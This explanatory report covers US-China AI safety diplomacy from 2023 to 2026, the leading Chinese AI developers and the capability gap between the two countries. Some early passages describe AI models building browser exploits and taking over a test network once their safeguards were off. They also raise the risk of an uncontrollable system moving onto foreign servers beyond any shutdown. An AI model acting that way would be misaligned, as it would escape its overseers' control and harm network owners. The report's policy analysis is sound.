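# US-China coordination on AI safety and the role of leading Chinese AI developers

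## What is being negotiated, and who are the parties?

During Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a government dialogue on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI). They also agreed to set up a direct line between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A safety measure that only one country adopts therefore leaves much of the danger in place. The agreement is short. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a list of results from the visit published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, devotes three sentences to AI. They do not define an incident or list any risks.

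### The risks

Both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). An experiment at the research group Epoch AI shows what such misuse might look like. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, the security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model worked back from the fixes to the flaws and built attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Every attack needed only one click from the victim. Firefox has over 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A gang could run the model on its own machines in any country and attack people in any other.

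AI could cause an incident between governments without anyone intending it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to test whether AI models could break into it. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. The error affected only an exercise, but a similar one on a live network could let an AI agent (a model that works through a long task by itself) into a foreign bank or telephone company. That country's government would see an intrusion from a rival's territory and have no quick way of knowing that nobody had ordered it.

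Loss of control means that a system pursues some aim and its operators can no longer stop or correct it. The British test measured some of the abilities that such a system would need. Given only an objective, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every run it completed. The median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. The model was also following instructions, so the result is evidence of skill, not disobedience. But a system with that skill and no working off-switch could move onto servers abroad, where its maker's government has no authority to shut it down. In DigiChina's May 2026 forum of specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the analyst Paul Triolo wrote that Mythos, a powerful model from the US company Anthropic, had sharpened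 concern in both capitals about loss of control, cyberattacks and biological threats.

When AI is put to military use, the two governments are the users. Software that sorts radar and satellite data could misclassify a naval exercise near Taiwan as the start of an attack, leaving officers minutes to decide whether the warning is right. Neither military can manage this risk alone, because it depends on how the other side reacts. It isn't clear that the new dialogue covers this risk. Xinhua mentions a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, but separately from the AI item and with no reference to AI.

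### The developers

The leading Chinese developers mostly publish their models' weights, the trained numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can download and run it. Their American rivals mostly keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, which leaves the developer in control of the model, as Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* explains. After a hacking incident linked to China, the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Neither government could disable an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so a promise to withdraw dangerous models would be easier for Washington to keep than for Beijing.

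White, who toured China's AI companies in April 2026, reports in *Eight Days in China* that DeepSeek is the Chinese developer the others admire most. DeepSeek grew out of founder Liang Wenfeng's trading fund, High-Flyer, and released its open-weight V4 models during White's visit. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen family of models. It lets anyone use a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max freely but restricts commercial use of the largest version, according to the Japanese trade report *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, published by @IT.

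Moonshot AI is a start-up that was seeking new funding in April at a valuation of around $18 billion, according to White. Its main model is Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot first sold it as an online service on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Zhipu, which operates abroad as Z.ai and is listed in Hong Kong, makes the GLM series. It temporarily withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

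MiniMax, also listed in Hong Kong, publishes the open-weight model M3, and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, publishes the open-weight Hy3 Preview. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is the only one of the seven that keeps its strongest models closed. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview was the top Chinese entry in a public ranking by human users in March 2026.

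White found that every laboratory on the tour treated openness as the default. But commercial terms have been tightening. Moonshot, for example, attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor, K2. People outside China use these models too. Seven of the ten busiest models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes software developers' requests to hundreds of models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

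On the American side, the main developers are Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4 Argon), all with closed models. Meta used to publish its Llama models but has since moved to a closed model, Muse Spark. In December, Amazon introduced Ergo, which PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* describes as an open-weight model for businesses that don't want to send their data to a model vendor.

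### How far apart the two countries are

After the September summit, President Trump told reporters, "We're leading by at least a year, maybe a year and a half" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Public measurements of the models show a smaller lead.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. It takes the best open-weight model's score on a composite of benchmarks and finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 had 368 points. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. The other 29 days are the time since that release, and any such estimate rises this way until the next open-weight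 release, then drops. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so China leads by about three months among models that anyone can download.

Raschka could compare only public models, and notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. Stronger unreleased systems in the United States could justify a larger estimate, perhaps even Trump's, but outsiders can't check it.

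In cybersecurity the gap looks wider. In October, Barry compared open and closed models for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The two best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

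Other testers broadly agree that Chinese models trail American ones at cyber tasks, but agree less on the size of the gap. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged the earlier GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at these tasks than the strongest closed American models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows the same model, from June, performing about as well on narrow cyber tasks as a closed Anthropic model from February, a lag of about four months. The narrowest gap comes from a November test by the evaluation company Vals, in which a DeepSeek model met 73% of its objectives in simulated break-ins, compared with 81% for an OpenAI model that only approved customers can use. In the harder scenario, where the model had to get through one company's network to reach another's, the DeepSeek model met 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model met 27, according to Mediafax's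 *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of the test. The gap therefore seems to depend a good deal on how many successive steps a task requires.

A lag of a few months gives defenders a little time to repair their systems. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which alarmed both governments in the spring, scored 165 on Epoch AI's cyber index. By October, a model that was free to download had scored 160.

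*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much electrical power the buildings could use, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales. They estimate that the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

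A single data centre is a poor measure of a country's computing power, and Chinese developers also rent chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates China's total access this year at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about a million of them through foreign cloud services, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Still, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, Bogaart and colleagues report.

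The same institute estimates that the United States has about 16 times more computing power for training AI than China, yet its models are only about six and a half months ahead. It attributes part of China's success to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Beijing rejects American accusations about distillation, which has become a separate dispute from the one over chip exports.

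### How summit diplomacy works

Officials settle most of a summit's wording in preparatory talks, and who those officials are affects what gets discussed. In July, Reuters' sources expected Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead the American side, and Triolo predicted that the two sides would try to define basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. When the teams met in New York just before Xi's visit, they discussed AI as part of their trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that the economic officials there talked about sharing information on AI risks and giving each other early warning.

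Afterwards each government publishes its own account, called a readout. A fact sheet is a similar document that lists results. Neither has the force of a treaty, and each government chooses what to include. Washington's version for September is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its passage on AI, which appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), matches the Chinese one almost word for word. The differences are Trump's preferred term "super intelligence" and the timing of the next exchange, which is "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese. The close match suggests that officials agreed the wording beforehand. The two accounts differ more on other subjects. For example, the White House listed Chinese purchases of American coal, which are not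 among Beijing's eight points.

A topic's absence from a fact sheet proves little about whether it was discussed. The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals* pointed out that the American fact sheet on Trump's May visit to Beijing did not mention Taiwan, although the subject had reportedly been prominent in the private talks. Spoken remarks can also differ from the agreed text. In the September talks, Xi urged the two countries to draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'*. Trump told reporters that he was "not looking to open it up".

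News coverage easily confuses the official delegation, the business delegation and the guests at a state banquet. The official delegation consists of ministers, advisers and diplomats, and only they can commit their government. A business delegation is a group of executives who travel with a leader, usually to sign contracts or look for them. The host draws up the guest list for a state banquet, and an invitation does not give a guest a role in the talks. Business Today reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were at the White House dinner for Xi. Both attended as guests in their own capital, and being on the guest list is not evidence that either had a part in the AI agreement.

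Talks between governments, such as the new dialogue, are called Track 1. Track 2 talks are organised meetings between experts who hold no office, and Track 1.5 talks also include officials, who do not speak for their governments. Experts can try out ideas that an official could not raise without seeming to concede something, but nothing they agree is binding. White's eight days among the Chinese laboratories were less formal than any of these. White had conversations with founders, engineers and investors, many of them over dinner, and had no negotiating agenda.

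## What did Washington and Beijing agree on AI before 2026?

Between 2023 and 2025 the two governments endorsed one international declaration on AI safety, held one formal meeting about AI risks, backed each other's resolutions at the United Nations (UN) and issued one joint statement about nuclear weapons. None of it was legally binding. They went beyond promising to talk, study or cooperate only in the nuclear statement, issued two months before President Biden left office.

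### Bletchley and Woodside

The United States and China both endorsed the closing text of the first global summit on AI safety, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. The declaration warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. It singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and it includes the possibility that a system will not act as its makers intended. By endorsing the declaration, Beijing accepted in writing that loss of control was an appropriate subject for governments to address.

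The commitments are much weaker than the warnings. The countries resolve to identify shared risks, support an international network of safety research and meet again in 2024. They also resolve to build safety policies at home, but an allowance for "national circumstances" lets each government decide what those policies contain. The commitments do not require governments to test models or report accidents.

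China did not take part in the more practical talks at Bletchley. On the second day, a smaller group discussed how governments and AI companies could work together on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union as participants, including the United States but not China.

Two weeks later, on 15 November, Biden hosted Xi in Woodside, California. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, in which the leaders affirm the need to address the risks of advanced systems through talks between their governments. As the Carnegie Endowment (2023) pointed out at the time, neither side explained what form the talks would take or what they would cover. The Chinese statement was vaguer still, listing AI with counter-narcotics and other subjects for cooperation. But Beijing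 did want people to know about the agreement, and Xinhua published a separate notice about it, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023).

In private, Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), which draws on interviews with Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and with people who attended the later talks. Sullivan believed they were sincere, but thought the Chinese felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected the process to take years. The American readout contains no mention of an emergency line, and the two governments did not agree on one until September 2026.

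### The Geneva talks

The talks promised at Woodside took six months to arrange and lasted one day, 14 May 2024, in Geneva.

American officials lowered expectations before the Geneva talks. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* reports that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced AI and on how each country deals with them. They ruled out a joint statement and joint research. They also said they would not negotiate over America's "technology protection policies", which include its controls on chip exports and were the subject Beijing cared about most.

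China had other reasons to join the talks. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told the South China Morning Post (2024) that Beijing hoped to gain insight and influence through such discussions and to present itself as a responsible power with a leading role in setting international rules.

Two officials led the American side: Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology and national security at the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department, which administers export controls, also sent people. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Chinese readout, which Geopolitechs' *China's readout* translates in full, lists five other bodies:

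- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy
- the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office

Neither government's list includes a defence ministry.

Each side published its own account the next day, and each included a complaint. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) describes the discussion as candid and constructive, and says the Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". It gives no examples, but Geopolitechs' *A few thoughts* takes the phrase to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and suggests that American officials had a domestic audience in mind with an election coming. Keaten and Chan's *In first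 AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024), written for the Associated Press, reports that the Chinese delegation protested against American "restrictions and pressure" on China's AI industry. The delegation also argued that the UN should lead AI governance, while the American statement refers only to building "global consensus".

*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* cites four people in the room who describe a worse meeting than either readout suggests. They said the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly moved on to export controls. The four are anonymous, and theirs is recognisably the American version of events. If they are right, the Chinese team dismissed a risk that its government had acknowledged at Bletchley half a year earlier. Sullivan's explanation is that Chinese officials expected AI to spread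 through factories and services, and so found extreme risks at the frontier less relevant. They also tended to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

The Geneva talks produced no binding commitments. The United States affirmed the need to keep lines of communication open, and both sides recommitted to what their presidents had agreed at Woodside.

### Why no second round followed

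A second round of AI talks looked likely by the end of August 2024, when Sullivan spent three days in China. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) says the two sides agreed to hold another round "at an appropriate time". Yang Tao repeated this to the press, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2024). The American wording was more cautious. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentions only "next steps" on AI safety, though in the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024) Sullivan did speak of work towards another round.

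The round never took place, and neither government seems to have explained why. Part of the reason was the US election, which came ten weeks after Sullivan's trip. The phrase "an appropriate time" let either side wait for the result. Beijing's lack of urgency and Washington's continued lack of anything to offer on chips probably mattered too. After the election, the decision passed to people who didn't want the talks. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue them but found it "far more laissez-faire" and not especially interested. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes the result as a two-year freeze, from May 2024 to May 2026, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

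### Two resolutions at the United Nations

Diplomacy at the UN went better, perhaps because it required so little of either country. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, though one American official told Breaking Defense that the United States had "negotiated very hard" with China over the text. In July the Assembly adopted, also by consensus, a Chinese resolution on helping countries build their own AI capacity. East View Press' *AI for Good* presents it as one of a series of Chinese initiatives, together with an action plan for developing countries and, in 2025, a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization.

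Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both presidents cited this when they next met. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so co-sponsorship did not oblige either country to change its policies. The American text also covers only non-military AI. Washington's priority was the safety of AI systems, while Beijing's was access to them.

### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

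That meeting took place in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump's election victory. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The readout also stressed that both countries should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently.

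China's first readout included the sentence on nuclear weapons but omitted the sentence on military AI and the commitment to address AI's risks, as the side-by-side texts in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* show. Both omitted parts appear, in words very close to the American ones, in a longer account dated the following day, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Beijing has therefore endorsed the whole passage.

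Washington had wanted something like this for at least a year and a half. In a June 2023 speech, Sullivan proposed a global accord that AI should never authorise the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. The Americans were also pressing China to drop its long resistance to nuclear arms talks, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Before the Geneva meeting, officials would not say whether AI in nuclear command would come up, and neither readout mentions it. As late as September 2024, China declined to endorse a Seoul conference document on military AI that contained a similar principle.

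What changed Beijing's mind in the next two months is not public. When a reporter asked Sullivan in Lima, he replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," and left it to reporters to "fill in the gaps" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). Xi may have preferred making a promise directly to Biden, at their last meeting, to signing up to a document drafted by a group of American partners, but this is a guess.

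The sentence mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but later descriptions of it are broader. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* says the two sides agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, treats the agreement as covering both authorising and executing a launch.

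The Lima statement leaves much of what happens before that decision open to AI. Early warning is the most worrying case, because a president who ordered a strike after a false alarm from software would still have made a human decision, as the statement requires. The statement also allows command-support software that ranks the options for retaliation, recommends targets and estimates how many minutes remain. A leader with six minutes and one recommendation on the screen has control only in a limited sense, and the statement does not define "human control".

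American policy was already broader than the joint statement. Three weeks before Lima, Biden issued a memorandum on AI and national security, restating the position that a human should stay in the loop for "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, according to *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024). "Informing" suggests that the policy extends to the warning and advice that come before a decision, which the joint statement does not address. Either China would not go that far or the United States did not insist on it.

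The statement has no provision for verification either, so each government has to take the other's word. It doesn't require the two countries to describe their systems to each other or open them to inspection. Software inside a command network is also harder to verify than missiles, which inspectors can count, because it is secret and its owner can change it quickly.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. In their view, each had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. Sullivan told reporters that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons over to a machine, but that it was dangerous for two nuclear powers with advanced AI to be unable to agree on "basically anything" in this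 area, and that "you need to start somewhere". On either account, the Lima promise changed neither country's behaviour at the time, but it gave later negotiators a sentence that both presidents had approved.

Some Chinese scholars want to use the statement that way. According to a summary in AI Safety in China, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to extend it to Britain, France and Russia and add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and wants Washington and Beijing to agree on specific red lines instead.

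### Paris and Busan

On 10 and 11 February 2025, less than a month after Trump returned to office, France hosted the third of the AI summits that had begun at Bletchley. About 60 countries, including China, signed its closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He also warned them against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments.

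This split is easy to overinterpret. The Paris statement covered catastrophic risk much less than the Bletchley declaration had, and Britain objected partly to its thin treatment of national security. The statement imposed no safety duties, so China's signature and the US refusal did not change either country's obligations. The summit did show that Washington no longer wanted to negotiate about AI safety in large international gatherings. China could now appear there as the more cooperative power, one of the motives Tong Zhao had seen in its approach to Geneva.

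Trump and Xi held their first meeting of Trump's second term on 30 October 2025, at an air base in Busan, South Korea, to call a truce in a trade war. The United States lowered some tariffs, and China suspended new controls on exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. AI safety hardly figured. China's readout listed AI among several areas with good prospects for cooperation, along with illegal immigration, telephone fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The White House's fact sheet did not mention cooperation on AI. Trump told reporters afterwards that they had discussed chips, but not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line at the time.

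China mentioned AI without setting a date for talks or naming officials to hold them. But the mention put AI back among the topics the two presidents could discuss, seven months before they agreed to reopen the dialogue.

### What each side took from it

Former American officials and analysts mostly blame the failure at Geneva on whom each side sent and what it wanted to discuss. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the United States sent technical experts for a detailed conversation about extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander make the same objection and fear a repeat because of rumours that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, to the first round in 2026. They want each delegation to combine senior officials with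 specialists.

The published lists support this only in part. Chhabra and Center, the two American leaders, worked on technology policy, as an essay on Project Syndicate notes, which is not the same as being engineers. China brought its science ministry and its internet regulator. But a list of ministries doesn't reveal whether the people they sent knew how to test a model, and here the participants' memories count for more. The choice of chairman is also telling. Geopolitechs points out that the foreign ministry gave the job to its North America department and not to its arms control department. Beijing was treating AI as one more item in its relations with Washington. (MacCarthy and Schonander also describe Geneva as a meeting about military AI, which is hard to square with two readouts that never mention it.)

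No Chinese official appears to have answered the objection directly. The closest thing to a reply is the argument that Washington made AI political first. Chinese observers quoted in *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, complained that America's obsession with AI as a field of competition prevented cooperation. On this view, chip controls are a relevant topic for a diplomat to raise at a meeting on AI.

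Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made a sharper version of the argument in May 2026. Cai wrote that China would exchange testing methods and incident reports on equal terms but would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined. Beijing could easily see an agenda of extreme risks that way when the side with the stronger models had chosen it and chips were excluded in advance. The point has some force, though it doesn't explain why the Chinese delegation said so little about risks that its government had already acknowledged. Others in China wanted participants from outside government, as Xu and Sun (2024) urged a month after Geneva in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*.

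Singer recalls that in 2024 Washington rejected a "chips for safety" trade, in which it would have eased export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and argues that it should reject such a trade again. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was ever sincere in showing little interest in the most advanced AI. Remler thinks China fell behind because it lacked computing power, which some heads of its leading laboratories have admitted.

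Beijing had reason to doubt that an AI agreement with Washington would survive an American election. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan for any assurance that Trump would carry out the AI agreement, he replied, "No, obviously not." The dialogue lapsed within weeks. Even so, some Chinese experts wanted it back before Washington did. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for the governments to revive their talks, four months before the two presidents agreed to do so.

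## What have Trump and Xi agreed on AI in 2026?

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. On AI, both governments have put the dialogue and the incident channel in writing. Any other result, including a statement about keeping humans involved in major military decisions, is known only from one side's account.

### Beijing in May

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention AI when he briefed reporters on what Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing. He spoke on the last evening of Trump's visit, which ran from 13 to 15 May, after the presidents had spent nearly nine hours together. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) gives his answers in full. Wang listed eight fields in which the two countries would have more exchanges, including military relations,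 public health and tourism. He also discussed Taiwan, trade, the Middle East and Ukraine.

The White House fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI either. It covers Iran, North Korea, rare earths and two new intergovernmental bodies for economic matters, the Board of Trade and the Board of Investment. It includes even a detail such as China's resumption of poultry imports from American states free of bird flu.

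On 19 May, four days after Trump's visit to China ended, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had had constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to hold a dialogue on it between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo was answering a question at a daily briefing, so the ministry may not have planned an announcement that day. The US confirmed the agreement only informally, in remarks by Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

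The simplest explanation for the two silences is that the presidents had agreed only to talk. They had no date, agenda or delegations to announce, and the White House wanted to advertise sales of aircraft and soybeans. This is a guess, but it fits the slow progress that summer.

The two governments also gave different reasons for the dialogue. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance for the good of humanity. Bessent said in May that the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, according to Quartz (2026). Bessent's aim is harder for Beijing to accept because most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, while Guo's aim doesn't require restricting what any Chinese company releases.

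### From Beijing to New York

Bessent thought in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July at the latest. According to Quartz, the governments still had no date, place, agenda or list of participants on 21 July, though they meant to meet before Xi's September visit. China expected to spend another month deciding which ministries should send people. It wanted technical rather than political talks on AI, which was a promising sign after Geneva.

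The 20 September talks don't look very technical. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York for trade consultations. The Xinhua report carried by China Daily is four sentences long, and only the last mentions AI, saying that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". The report names no scientist, regulator or security official on either side, although some may have been there. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent used the meetings to work on the incident channel.

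The New York talks were probably the first round of the 2026 dialogue. When the governments published their results a few days later, both referred to the "next exchange" on AI, which implies an earlier one. The only other possible earlier exchange is the Geneva meeting of May 2024, which took place under a different American president.

In 2026 both governments assigned the AI talks to their trade negotiators, whereas diplomats and national security officials had led the 2024 talks in Geneva. Geopolitechs likens Beijing's approach in 2024 to its earlier climate talks with Washington, which also served to steady the wider relationship.

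Because Bessent and He already meet for other reasons, a further round should need less arranging than Geneva did, but a quarrel over tariffs could also stop the AI talks. Neither government has publicly named a team of specialists to handle the technical work. Beijing doesn't appear to have said whether He will lead the dialogue from now on. Xinhua's account of New York doesn't mention Cai Qi, the senior party figure who was earlier rumoured to be in charge.

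### The Washington texts

Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September during a public argument about AI. The researcher Jacob Coxon had recently resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk then called for stricter regulation of frontier models, and Amodei argued that this would require cooperation with China. Trump dismissed the fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the AI race, while China's leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States win it.

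Trump wrote on social media on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position. A few hours later, Xi said in his opening remarks that the two countries had a responsibility to manage AI for good and keep it "always under human control", according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). ChinaTechNews reports that during the talks Xi proposed that the two sides continue their AI dialogue and guard together against the technology's misuse. Xi clearly wanted more joint work than Trump did, but neither proposed limiting what developers may build, so Trump's account of the Chinese position was not entirely wrong.

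The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday, 25 September. Xinhua followed on Saturday with a bulletin on AI alone, *Urgent* (2026), and published its full list of eight results about four and a half hours later. The State Council, China's cabinet, published the same wording as the full list.

The first sentence of the AI passage sets up the dialogue, and both the American and Chinese versions give its purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Exchanging views doesn't require either government to decide or disclose anything, or to produce a document. In the American version the two countries "established" the dialogue, as if this were already done, while in the Chinese version they "agree on the establishment" of it.

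The two governments' sentences on the incident channel do not differ in this way. Both governments wrote that they had agreed to establish it, so neither claimed in September that it was already working. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

A more important difference is that Washington's text promised the next exchange "by" November and Beijing's "in" November. The American wording would have allowed officials to meet in October, while the Chinese wording tied the exchange to the month in which Xi would host Trump at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Korea Times took even the American version as a reference to that meeting. If so, the "exchange" would be a conversation between the presidents, and officials would not need to meet separately. Xinhua's bulletin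 called it the "next round", which sounds more like a meeting between delegations. Neither government has clarified what kind of exchange it meant, and it later became hard to tell whether they had kept the promise.

The two governments also placed the AI passage alongside different topics. The White House put it under a heading about making the world safer for Americans, just after Trump's call for arms control talks with Russia and China, according to a reprint in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua's list has AI as the seventh of eight items, between cooperation against drugs and the loan of two pandas to Atlanta.

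### A disputed name

The White House wrote that the two countries had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" for "applicable technologies", according to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* (2026). Cooperativa's *China y EE.UU. lograron acuerdo sobre carbón y abrieron canal de diálogo* (2026) compared the American and Chinese texts and found that the Chinese one has no such sentence and uses "AI" throughout.

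The evidence that Xi agreed to Trump's new name for AI is weak. Trump had adopted it just that week, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The morning after the state dinner, he wrote only that Xi, like almost everyone else, had seemed to prefer it, according to Reporter's *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία* (2026), a Greek account that draws on the Associated Press. Xi had not commented in public, and his interpreters kept using the ordinary Chinese term.

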